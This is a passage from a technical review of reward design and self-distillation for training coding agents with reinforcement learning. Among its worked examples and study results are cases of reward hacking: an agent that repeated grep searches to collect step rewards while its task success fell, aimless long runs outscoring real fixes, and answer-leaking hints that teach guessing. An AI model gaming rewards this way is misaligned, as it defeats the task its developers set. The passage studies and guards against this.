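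Liu and colleagues also trained agents for simulated conversations in which each speaker has a private goal. With Llama 3.1 8B, the goal score in hard scenarios rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, though the paper describes them as 14% and 48%. Training the policy directly on the preferences with multi-turn DPO did substantially worse than ordinary GRPO in these conversations, so the preferences were more useful as a source of step rewards than as the training objective.

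None of these experiments involved code. iStar would avoid the overhead of restoring repositories, which is the main obstacle for the branching methods, but it would need tasks on which the agent both succeeds and fails, and a second model trained alongside the policy. Because a coding run has dozens of steps and each pair provides only one comparison, iStar would probably also need far more pairs than it does for a short shopping task.

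## Combining step rewards with the final result

A run gets one final reward from the tests but may get a small step reward a hundred times, so the step rewards can add up to more than the final reward they were meant to supplement. A trainer can add the two rewards before computing the advantage, add a correction to each step's advantage afterwards, multiply one reward by the other, or give step rewards only when the final result is good enough.

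### When a long failure outscores a short success

Of the eight attempts at the date bug, two succeed in eight steps each. Five make the half-right edit to A and submit after five steps. The last one searches and reads for 40 steps and reaches the step limit without submitting anything. If the trainer adds 0.05 for every command that runs without an error, and all the commands do, the successful runs get 1 for success plus 8 × 0.05, or 1.40 each. The short failures get 0.25 each. The long failure gets 40 × 0.05 = 2.00, the highest total, even though it never tried to fix the bug.

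Here are the advantages of the three kinds of run under several rules, using GRPO's scaling:

| Rule | Successes | Long failure | Short failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | +1.62 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Add all step rewards to the result first | +0.89 | +1.72 | −0.70 |
| Add each step's own reward to its advantage afterwards | +1.67 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Multiply the result by the sum of step rewards | +1.62 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
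| Pay step rewards only if the run submits a change | +1.60 | −0.91 | −0.46 |
| Pay step rewards only if the tests pass | +1.62 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

Adding first is the only rule here that ranks the failed run highest, and it reinforces the 40 aimless steps almost twice as strongly as the repair. Multiplication prevents this because a failed run has a final result of zero, which makes its combined reward zero whatever its step rewards. But this also erases every difference between failed runs, so a group of eight failures still provides no training signal.

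A correction added afterwards is safe here because each step receives only its own reward of 0.05. SWE-MILE's additive correction is similar because a step gets only a small share of later rewards. If each step instead received its own reward plus all later step rewards, the first step of the long failure would get −0.54 + 2.00 = +1.46, and training would encourage the first 30 of its 40 steps.

The gate that requires only a submitted change is easier to get around. If the long failed run had made any edit at step 39 and submitted at step 40, it would have kept its 2.00 and ranked first again.

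Adding step rewards to the final reward before comparing runs gives trainers a signal even when every run fails. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, adds 0.1 for each successful tool call and deducts 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed runs that would all have scored 0 might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, and the update favours the first. However, that run only has the best record of tool calls, and may not have come closest to finishing the task.

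Rewarding progress instead of activity avoids the reversal. In Ma and colleagues' ProCredit, a run's total is the final result plus a multiple of its progress on the task's checks between start and finish. The long failure made no progress, so it would gain nothing from its 40 steps. A successful run passes all the checks, so every success outscores every failure. Ma and colleagues also show that adding the progress term doesn't change which policies are best if the task is solvable.

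That guarantee applies only to the best policies, and a policy in training is usually far from the best. As with SWE-MILE's potentials, a policy that always makes partial progress but never fixes the bug can receive more reward on average than one that occasionally fixes it.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for when step rewards are safe to maximise. In every situation, any action that leads to the highest total step reward from that point on must also lead to the best final result. A step score can look reasonable in isolation and still fail this condition. Rewarding valid commands fails it because, on the last step before the limit, another search earns the same 0.05 as submitting a finished repair, so the step rewards don't favour submitting.

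### A gate in front of the step rewards

With a weak model, the damage can come from comparing failures with one another. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a coding agent with these final rewards:

- −2 if the agent never submits
- −1 if it submits without changing the repository
- 0 if it submits a patch that fails the tests
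- 10 if the patch passes

Each step could also earn a reward of up to 0.4. The agent got 0.1 for a correctly formatted response, 0.1 for a tool call that executed, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit command. A web search earned 0.1 instead of 0.2.

With direct addition, a successful eight-step run would earn 10 + 8 × 0.4 = 13.2, far more than any failure, but the agent almost never succeeded. A five-step run that submits a failing patch earns 2.0, while a run that repeats a shell search until the limit of 15 steps earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4.0. The agent learned to run the text-search command "grep" repeatedly until its steps ran out, and its total reward kept rising while its reward for the final result fell.

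Gated Reward Accumulation (G-RA) gives each reward a priority. A lower-priority reward counts only if the one above it clears a threshold. The final result comes first, then the format, then the two rewards for tool use. A badly formatted step therefore earns nothing for its tool call, and a run that submits nothing or an empty patch loses all its step rewards. Under G-RA, the endless search scores −2. The paper's formula would also remove the step rewards when a patch fails the tests, because the final reward of 0 only equals the threshold, but in the description of the experiments such a patch keeps them.

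Sun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which first imitated about 3,000 runs by DeepSeek-V3 and then trained with GRPO on four A100 GPUs. These are the percentages on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three random seeds:

| Training | Submitted | Changed the repository before submitting | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Direct addition, 100 updates | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
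| G-RA, 75 updates | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| G-RA, 100 updates | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

The gate clearly prevented the collapse, but it did not produce an agent that fixes bugs. The success rate stayed at 0.2%, or one task out of 500. After 75 updates, about three quarters of the submissions contained no change. This is expected from the reward scale, because an empty submission gets −1 and not submitting at all gets −2.

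Sun and colleagues also varied the gate's threshold. With the gate fully open, the share of runs that submitted fell to zero after 75 updates. When the gate opened only for solved tasks, training was stable, but the model improved more slowly than with a gate that required only a submission. The strictest gate therefore gives a weak model little to learn from, but a looser one rewards behavior that may have nothing to do with the bug.

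A stronger model seems to gain little from G-RA, which did about as well as plain GRPO in Cui and colleagues' comparison. Such a model rarely needs a reward for calling its tools correctly. A strict gate makes more sense when the extra signal measures the quality of the work. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) compares complete implementations of the same task and shifts credit only among runs that pass the tests.

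### Changing the size of the credit but not its sign

A trainer can also multiply the advantage instead of the reward. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, propose a method called TASPO, which gives step t the advantage

Advₜ = wₜ × Adv

where Adv is the run's GRPO advantage. Every weight wₜ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε less than 1, and the weights in a run average 1. Step feedback can therefore move credit around within a run, but it cannot change the run's average credit or turn a failure's credit positive. The long failure in the date example would keep an average of −0.54 however well its steps scored.

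The weights come from advice that the model sees only during training. An analyst model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracts advice from successful runs on the same task and keeps what applies to the run in question. The policy then computes the probability of each action twice, with the advice in its context and without it. If the advice makes an action more likely, the action has support. Its score d is the average change in the log-probability of its tokens, minus the average for the run. The weight is

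q = tanh(sign(Adv) × d / τ)

w = 1 + (ε / 2) × (q − mean of q)

The tanh function limits q to between −1 and 1, and τ sets how sensitive it is. The sign matters because a larger weight on a failed run means a larger penalty, so without the sign, the best-supported steps of a failed run would be penalized the most.

For example, suppose a failed attempt at the date bug has four steps, and the advice is to look for other code that uses the parser before submitting. With ε = 0.5 and invented values for d / τ, the calculation gives:

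| Step | d / τ | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | +1.0 | 0.81 | −0.44 |
| Read A | +0.2 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Edit A | −0.2 | 1.05 | −0.57 |
| Submit | −1.0 | 1.19 | −0.64 |

The premature submission gets the largest penalty, but the search that found both files still gets a negative advantage, as it always will in a failed run under this rule. DM-PRM's judge could give such a search positive credit. TASPO limits both the harm from bad step labels and the benefit of good ones, so which method is better depends on how reliable the labels are.

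Yang and colleagues compared TASPO with GRPO on ALFWorld, WebShop and search questions, with the same number of runs and updates for both. The figures are success rates, or the share of exactly correct answers for the search questions, averaged over three training seeds:

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 74.2 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| | TASPO | 86.3 | 43.4 | 78.1 |
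| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 78.9 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| | TASPO | 90.0 | 49.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 39.1 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| | TASPO | 66.5 | 46.7 | 64.8 |

Yang and colleagues base their case for multiplying on a separate ALFWorld test against self-distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions it makes when it can see extra information. Self-distillation alone reached 28.1%, GRPO 75.0%, GRPO with self-distillation as a second loss 81.7%, and TASPO 87.9%. They attribute the gap to conflicting objectives, since a second loss pulls the model towards whatever the advice makes likely, even where that does not lead to success.

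The quality of the advice mattered about as much as the rule. With a generic description of the skill as advice, the 3B model completed 76.9% of the household tasks, only 2.7 points more than with GRPO. It completed 81.1% with advice from the most similar successful run, and 86.3% with advice matched to the run's own history. Weighting single tokens instead of whole actions lowered the result to 79.7%.

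None of these tasks involved code, and TASPO can't help with bugs so hard that all eight runs fail. In that case, there is no successful run to take advice from, and the advantage is zero, so weighting it has no effect. The description of the experiments also leaves the values of ε and τ blank, although ε controls how much the step feedback counts.

### Run length, shared scales and unlike steps

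Most of these rules include normalisation, which subtracts a group average and usually divides by a standard deviation. Normalisation can distort step rewards even when each one is accurate. *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies three faults that appear when a trainer adds step scores to GRPO, and presents a method, PASS, with a fix for each.

GRPO's version for step scores adds up all the later scores, which causes a problem called the cumulative trap. If the scores are mostly positive, a longer run collects more, and the model learns to add unnecessary steps. If they are mostly negative, further steps lower the total, and the model learns to stop exploring. PASS replaces the sum with an average. In the date example, every run averages 0.05 per step, so the long failed run no longer scores higher than the others. However, a run that makes the same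 progress in 16 steps instead of eight gets half the average, even if the extra steps were sensible checks.

A second fault is that when a trainer adds the final result, the step scores and a format score into one total and then normalises it, the component that varies most dominates. PASS normalises each component separately before adding them. This alone does not fix the date example. Normalised separately, the step totals give advantages of +2.46 for the long failure and −0.17 for the successes. When these are added to the outcome advantages with equal weight, the long failure still scores higher, at 1.92 against 1.45 for the successes. With a weight of 0.2 on the step advantages, the figures are −0.05 and 1.59. Separate normalisation keeps the meaning of the weight consistent across groups, but the trainer still has to choose it.

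The remaining problem is that the scored pieces differ in size from the decisions their scores are supposed to judge. PASS groups neighbouring pieces with similar scores and gives each group one shared credit.

Wang and colleagues tested PASS on mathematics, using scores from a trained PRM, and on questions that require several facts, using scores from a form of distillation. PASS had higher first-attempt accuracy than GRPO in every setting. Those tasks have no environment that changes as the model works, so the results are weak evidence of how PASS would perform on repositories.

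Other methods normalise the scores of individual steps instead of totals. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, normalises each step's score using the mean and standard deviation over every step of every run in the group, then adds a multiple of the normalised score to the outcome advantage. In the date example, all the steps earned the same 0.05, so their normalised scores would be zero and the useless bonus would disappear. But long runs have more influence over the mean and standard deviation. The long failure supplies 40 of the group's 81 steps, so its scores largely determine the average.

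Normalising over all steps also compares steps taken in unlike situations. In SWE-MILE's successful eight-step run, reading file A earned 0.02 and the edit to B earned 0.1205, while the average was 0.031. Normalised within that run, the edit gets about +2.0 and the reading gets −0.25. The agent could not have made the repair without reading A, but that step scores below average because it is not an edit. Cui and colleagues cite all three problems (length, shared statistics and unlike situations) as their reasons for leaving step credit unnormalised. They chose RLOO for the outcome because its advantages always lie between −1 and 1, so they can set the size of the step credit against a fixed scale.

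The step scores themselves need a different correction when they are biased, since a trained scorer can rate fluent but wrong work highly. *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (2026) shifts the scores of all the wrong answers to a problem so that they average zero. Some wrong answers still score higher than others, but wrong answers as a group gain nothing. A model trained this way solved 74.9% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.7% for training on outcomes alone. Because the shift controls only the average, an individual wrong answer can still score highly. In the date example, the long failure would still have a step total of 1.46 after the shift, slightly more than a successful run's 1.40.

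### What developers of deployed models report

Companies that sell coding models have described rewards of this kind, at a far larger scale than the experiments above. MiniMax's M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for any one token, and its runs can reach 192,000 tokens. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the reward at each step is

r = α × r_process + β × r_speed + r_perf

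where r_perf measures performance on the task and α and β are weights. The advantage of a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, minus a baseline. MiniMax therefore adds the signals before computing the advantage, the arrangement that goes wrong in the date example if the step rewards are too large.

The process reward penalises mixing languages and malformed tool calls, and it rewards well-structured reasoning. It mostly concerns how the model behaves, and the description doesn't tie it to passing tests or finding the right file. Such a penalty marks the faulty step but doesn't show what the model should have written. Cursor's Composer 2.5 addresses this with written corrections.

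The speed reward falls as the task takes longer relative to a reference time. MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), an earlier account of the training system, explains that completion time includes generating text, running tools and waiting for sub-agents. An agent can therefore get a higher reward by running independent commands in parallel. As written, the formula also rewards a run that fails quickly. A large β could encourage the agent to give up early, unless the task reward outweighs the speed reward or MiniMax applies a condition that the formula omits.

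The report's section on reward design says that process rewards substantially improve credit assignment, but it does not give the reward weights or a comparison with training on task performance alone. The report is good evidence that a developer found these rewards usable in long runs. It cannot show how much they contributed to M2's performance, because the data, the training system and the model also changed.

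*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a more cautious rule. The final check decides whether a run succeeded. A separate process marks messages with definite errors, such as an invalid or repeated tool call, and reduces their advantage only if it is positive. An erroneous step in a successful run therefore gets less credit, while a failed run keeps its full negative signal. Because step feedback never increases an advantage, good steps cannot raise a failed run above a successful one.

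Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a reward without any judgement of individual steps:

R = S − λC

SWE-2's reward is S − λC, where S is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the run, and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The model has several effort levels, each with its own λ, and learns them all in a single training run. Cognition sets each λ to the slope of the original model's curve of success against cost at that level. If spending C gives a success rate of p(C), the average reward is p(C) − λC, which is highest where the slope of p equals λ. Suppose that at medium effort an extra dollar raises the success rate by four percentage points. With λ = 0.04, the agent gains nothing by spending slightly more or less, so it can raise its reward only by succeeding more often for the same money or equally often for less.

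With that λ, a success outranks a failure unless it costs at least $25 more. But in a group where every run fails, the cheapest failure gets the highest reward, which could teach the agent to give up early on hard tasks. A cost penalty also doesn't show which steps were wasteful. It gives a long success a lower reward than a short one, so training has to average over many runs to separate wasteful steps from useful ones.

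SWE-2 started from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Scores rose from 44.2% to 50.0% on Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1 Main, and from 88.3% to 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. At medium effort, SWE-2 took 53 steps per run, compared with 127 for Cognition's previous model, SWE-1.7, and made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps instead of 48.

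Cognition believes the cost penalties helped cause this behaviour, and a penalty on cost would be expected to shorten runs. But SWE-2 also has almost three times as many parameters as its predecessor's base model and three times as many training environments. The comparison with Kimi K3 holds the starting model fixed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of new tasks, stricter tests and a baseline that weights runs by length.

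According to Cognition, Kimi K3's developers controlled token use differently. They trained a separate expert model for each combination of subject and effort level, with a token budget that depended on the problem and changed during training. They then combined the experts by training one model to match them on its own outputs. Like a cost penalty, a token budget acts on the length of the whole run, and Cognition mentions no reward for individual steps.

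Measuring what any one of these terms contributes requires training the same model on the same tasks without that term. Cui and colleagues did this for SWE-MILE with nine billion parameters, a size at which a laboratory can afford the extra run. At 2.8 trillion parameters, a second full run is very expensive, and the result mostly benefits competitors.

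## Written corrections at a single step

If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, a penalty makes that call less likely but doesn't show which tool to use instead. The error message contains more information, and a hint listing the available tools contains even more. Self-distillation trains the model on such text directly, without converting it to a score. It doesn't need the text after training, whereas SWE-PRM's written warnings helped an agent only while the judge was running.

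### From a hint to new probabilities

One model plays two roles. The student is the model with the ordinary history h. The teacher is the same model with a hint f inserted just before the mistake. The teacher doesn't write anything. The training software runs the text that the student already wrote through the model again, this time with the hint in place, and records how the probabilities change. The loss is

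L = Σ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ, f) )

where the sum covers the tokens of the faulty step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's, it is Σ p log(p / q) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the two agree. Training adjusts only the student's side, since otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore hints.

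Suppose the agent in the date example wants to find the code that uses the parser. It calls "find_usages", which doesn't exist, and gets an error. The hint lists the real tools. For simplicity, treat each tool name as one token and ignore all other tokens. With invented probabilities, the calculation gives:

| Tool name | Without hint (p) | With hint (q) | log(q / p) | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
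| find_usages (doesn't exist) | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 0.28 |
| search | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.98 | 0.60 |
| read_file | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 | 0.12 |

The loss is 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.30 × 0.98 − 0.10 × 0.41 ≈ 1.16. One update with a learning rate of 1, adjusting one logit per name, reduces the loss to 0.29. The fourth column works like an advantage, but it covers every candidate, including two names the agent never tried. GRPO adjusts only what the agent wrote.

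TASPO also compares the model's probabilities with and without advice, but it uses the difference only to weight the outcome advantage. Here the hint determines the training target, so the model can learn even from a group in which every run fails.

### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed this idea into a training method called SDPO. They tested it on single programs, using 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback came from the failed program's output, such as a runtime error or a failed test, and from a correct program if another of the model's attempts had produced one.

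Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. The feedback came from a random half of the tests used for scoring, so part of the score reflects tests the model had trained against. SDPO needed little extra computation, because processing an existing attempt is much faster than generating a new one.

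The model did better with both sources of feedback than with either alone. After 60 updates, it solved 39.9% with program output, 42.6% with correct attempts and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt itself to the teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards repeating the attempt.

When Hübotter and colleagues averaged all the token advantages in an answer into a single number, SDPO still outperformed GRPO, so part of its gain does not depend on locating the mistake. Keeping a separate advantage for each token raised the score further.

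The teacher is limited by how well the model can use feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. The teacher also can't change too quickly. When it always used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged and the best score was 36.1%. A teacher frozen at its initial weights reached 48.8%, and two that gradually followed the student reached 49.3% and 50.6%.

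SDPO can make progress on a problem before the model has ever solved it. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model separately on each of nine very hard problems, using the errors from its own attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in context. The teacher could rarely solve these problems itself, so it can evidently identify a bad line without having the answer.

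Hübotter and colleagues left long agent runs to future work. They also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use without written feedback, using successful attempts as hints. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, but GRPO scored higher in biology with both models tested.

A trainer can also have the model write a new answer after reading the feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the model so that its first attempt matches the second attempt it makes after reading a critique. A second method trains the model to predict the critique. Both methods beat the paper's baselines on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, however, imitating the teacher's successful new answers reached only 42.7%, six points below SDPO.

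### Composer 2.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes training a commercial coding agent with written hints. The agent's runs can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one call to an unavailable tool among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a reminder of the available tools, and trains the student model to match more closely the probabilities produced with the hint, for that turn only. Training also keeps the ordinary reward for the whole run.

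Cursor applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication. The announcement gives benchmark results for the finished model but doesn't compare training with and without hints. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so the hints' contribution can't be determined from its overall improvement.

A later paper by researchers at Cursor and UC Berkeley supplies such a comparison, though with a different model. Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on software tasks while also teaching it seven habits for its final message. Each habit had a fixed hint, and the model trained on hints only at turns where it had failed to show the habit. The table gives the percentage of runs that showed three of the habits and the percentage of coding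 tasks passed:

| Training | Markdown table | Commands run | Suggested work | Coding tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding reward only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| With style rewards | 0 | 0 | 20 | 33 |
| With hints | 77 | 1 | 44 | 30 |
| With hints and style rewards | 85 | 64 | 85 | 33 |

Rewards alone could not teach the model to include a table, because it never included one by chance and so never earned the reward. Hints got the model to start including tables, and the rewards then helped make it do so consistently. But the hints did not help the agent solve more coding tasks, and Frans and colleagues did not design them for that purpose.

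Training with the hint also damaged the agent in two cases. In one experiment, the agent had to give a status report as a poem at every turn. Inserting the hint even at turns that already contained a poem reduced its coding success. Giving the hint loss too much weight made the agent's choices more random and its output longer, and its coding success then collapsed.

### Reminders for fixing bugs

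*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses written reminders to improve bug-fixing itself. After a failed run, it creates two kinds of reminder for the teacher. A global reminder gives advice based on the final test results and stays visible throughout the run. A local reminder points out something the agent overlooked in a command's output and is visible only for the next decision. In the date example, a local reminder after the test run might point to the failure that involves B.

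The student trains towards the reminded teacher on its failed runs and imitates its successful ones. Before this stage, the model imitated 8,000 successful runs and then practised following reminders on 2,000 examples. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved, always without reminders:

| Stage | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4 | 59.6 |
| After imitating successful runs | 53.6 | 61.4 |
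| After practice with reminders | 55.8 | 64.0 |
| After OPRD | 61.2 | 70.0 |

The last stage combines reminders with self-imitation, but the reminders seem to account for most of its gain. The 4B model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 41.6% to 47.9% in that stage. A version that applied the teacher's probabilities to all runs, with no self-imitation, reached 46.0%. Luo and colleagues did not compare OPRD with GRPO on the same tasks.

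The practice stage mattered because the student learns nothing from a reminder that doesn't change the teacher's behaviour. The original 4B model corrected its behaviour after only 45.8% of reminders, and practice raised this to 77.1%.

*HINT-SD* (2026) also places its feedback at the turns most relevant to a failure. Correcting only the first such turn beat the paper's baselines and avoided much of the work of writing feedback for every step.

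### Working backwards from the known patch

The developers' patch can also help a trainer construct good runs. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) does this with a method called P2T, in which the patch is privileged information: the trainer can use it, but the student never sees it. A language model works backwards from the patch to a graph of facts the agent must discover and milestones it must reach, with arrows for prerequisites. Each step then gets a progress score:

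progress = newly established items / items available at that point

The score is zero if any newly established item still lacks a prerequisite. In the date example, suppose that after the search in step 1, two facts are available, one in file A and one in file B. Reading A establishes one of the two facts, so it scores 1/2. Editing B at that point scores zero, because the agent has not yet found out why B needs changing.

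P2T builds a run in segments of ten steps. A strong model without access to the patch proposes several candidates for each segment, and P2T may rewrite one step in a candidate to steer it towards an available item. The rewritten step may mention only files and functions that have already appeared in the run, and it must pass a judging model's check that the run so far supports its claims. P2T chooses the shortest candidate that makes enough progress, keeps its first half and repeats the process. If the finished patch passes the tests, P2T trains the student to imitate the run.

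Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified after P2T training, compared with 39.6% after imitating ordinary successful runs by the same strong model. The average cost per task fell from $0.92 to $0.78. When both methods used the same number of training runs, P2T reached only 42.4%, so most of the gain came from the additional runs it could construct. Without the patch, the strong model had failed on 70.2% of the training tasks, so those tasks had no successful run to imitate. Using P2T's extra computation for four times as many ordinary attempts did not raise the score to P2T's level.

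P2T trains the student to imitate whole steps, while SDPO adjusts the student's probabilities on text the student wrote itself. The graph measures progress towards one known repair, so it can be a poor guide when a bug has several.

### How a better teacher can make the student worse

Self-distillation rests on the assumption that moving towards a better teacher improves the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail. Their counterexample has three actions:

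| Action | Reward | Student (p) | Teacher (q) | Change with SDPO's KL loss | Change with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

The changes are per unit of step size, for a very small step. The KL loss here is called reverse KL, because it averages over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Its update changes each probability in proportion to

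−p × ( log(p / q) − KL )

The student chooses the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher does, so the update cuts it sharply. The freed probability goes mostly to the bad action, because the update scales with p and the student chooses the bad action half the time. The excellent action gains little because it starts at 0.05. The average reward therefore falls, even though the teacher's average is higher than the student's.

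The proposed remedy, DistIL, adapts DAgger, a 2011 method in which a learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. DistIL replaces reverse KL with the cross-entropy

L = −Σ q log p

which moves the probabilities in proportion to q − p, directly towards the teacher. A small enough step then raises the average reward whenever the teacher is better on average, provided the model can represent the change and the situations it encounters stay the same. The bad action still becomes more likely in the example, because the teacher favours it too. The guarantee concerns the average, so it doesn't protect against every mistake the teacher makes.

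Both losses reach their minimum when the student matches the teacher. The damage in the example would therefore be temporary if the teacher stayed fixed and training continued long enough. In practice, the teacher and the hints keep changing, so the student may never reach that match.

The second flaw Agrawal and colleagues identify is that SDPO compares teacher and student token by token, without accounting for how an early choice determines which situations arise later. In a two-step example, this omission leaves the average reward at 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5. DistIL therefore adds a term that makes an earlier choice less likely if it tends to lead to large losses later. This could discourage useful exploration in a coding agent, because cross-entropy is high both where the student and teacher disagree and where the teacher spreads probability across many reasonable next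 actions.

Qwen3-8B solved 48.2% of LiveCodeBench problems when trained with DistIL, 46.7% with SDPO and 40.5% with GRPO. On science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1% and SDPO 73.0% after five hours of training. The evidence from coding agents is less favourable to DistIL. Luo and colleagues found that reverse KL did slightly better than forward KL (47.9% to 46.7%), and forward KL has the same token-level gradient as DistIL's cross-entropy. Frans and colleagues saw little difference between the two divergences. Neither group tested DistIL's term for later losses, but the choice of divergence seems to matter less in practice than the counterexample suggests.

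### Wrong hints and leaked answers

A wrong hint may do less harm than expected. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) found that students turned out similar whether their teacher was given correct or incorrect worked solutions. The teacher only adjusts probabilities on text the student has already written, and at most tokens both kinds of solution shift them in nearly the same direction. On problems with images, the updates from an incorrect and a correct solution had a cosine similarity of 0.72 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.77 for the updates from two correct solutions. The gap widened towards the end of the answer, where the incorrect solution's errors were.

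That result is less reassuring for short hints about a single action. A long solution with a wrong ending still contains useful reasoning, but a hint that names the wrong tool directly raises the probability that the model will choose that tool. Frans and colleagues guard against this by first testing each hint and keeping only those that improve the model's average performance when included in its context.

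That check cannot catch a hint that reveals the answer, because such a hint improves performance while it is visible. The student then learns to guess without evidence, as it does from runs steered by a judge that has seen the patch. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), the student at first picks up generally useful behaviour and improves quickly. As it approaches the teacher, what remains to be learned depends increasingly on the hidden answer, and the student starts to memorise which answer goes with which question.

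A teacher that has seen the answer also stops hesitating, which removes the caution that a student needs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, makes this observation and ranks the bare final answer as the riskiest thing to show the teacher. In mathematics, *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found that teachers referred to material the student could not see, with phrases such as "go back to the private reasoning DAG".

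P2T gives the clearest measurement of the damage in coding. The 32B model scored 50.4% with a check that each rewritten step follows from what the run has already revealed, and 43.2% without it. OPRD similarly discards reminders that reveal the reference patch. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) limits its hints for household tasks to objects the agent has already seen, and its shopping hints name the unmet requirement without giving the correct action.

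## When a task has many correct solutions

P2T measures progress towards the one repair that the project's developers chose, but most bugs have others. In the date example, file B fails after the edit to A because the parser now returns dates in a new form. Suppose B gets its dates through a small third file, C. An agent could leave B alone and have C convert the dates back to the old form. The run takes the same eight steps as before, except that the agent reads C in step 6 and edits C in step 7, and all 204 tests pass. If the reference patch changes A and B, different kinds of label treat the two fixes like this:

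| Label | Fix in A and B | Fix in A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files, scored against the reference patch | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| SWE-MILE's credit for finding relevant files | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| SWE-MILE's credit for test results | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Final tests | 1 | 1 |
| Reruns: change in the chance of success at step 6 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Rubric that names A and B | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The score against the reference patch is the F-beta score that SoRFT uses. Half of the files in the second fix appear in the reference patch, and half of the reference patch's files appear in the fix, so precision, recall and the score are all 0.5.

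SWE-MILE's penalty is much milder. B's path appeared in the search results but the agent never opened the file, so B counts 0.2 instead of 1. The agent loses no test credit and only 0.02 of navigation credit, which is very small compared with an outcome advantage of 0.86. Cui and colleagues write that the agent's objective is to bring the tests to their target states, not to reproduce the reference patch, and their weights are consistent with that.

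The result of the reruns depends on the agent. The figures in the table are based on an agent that finishes the repair 85% of the time after reading B but only 40% of the time after reading C, because it rarely writes conversion code. Reading C then lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.40, and the edit to C raises it to 1. The credit over the whole run still sums to 0.75. The label on reading C is accurate, since C is the riskier route for this agent, but it discourages the agent from getting better at that route.

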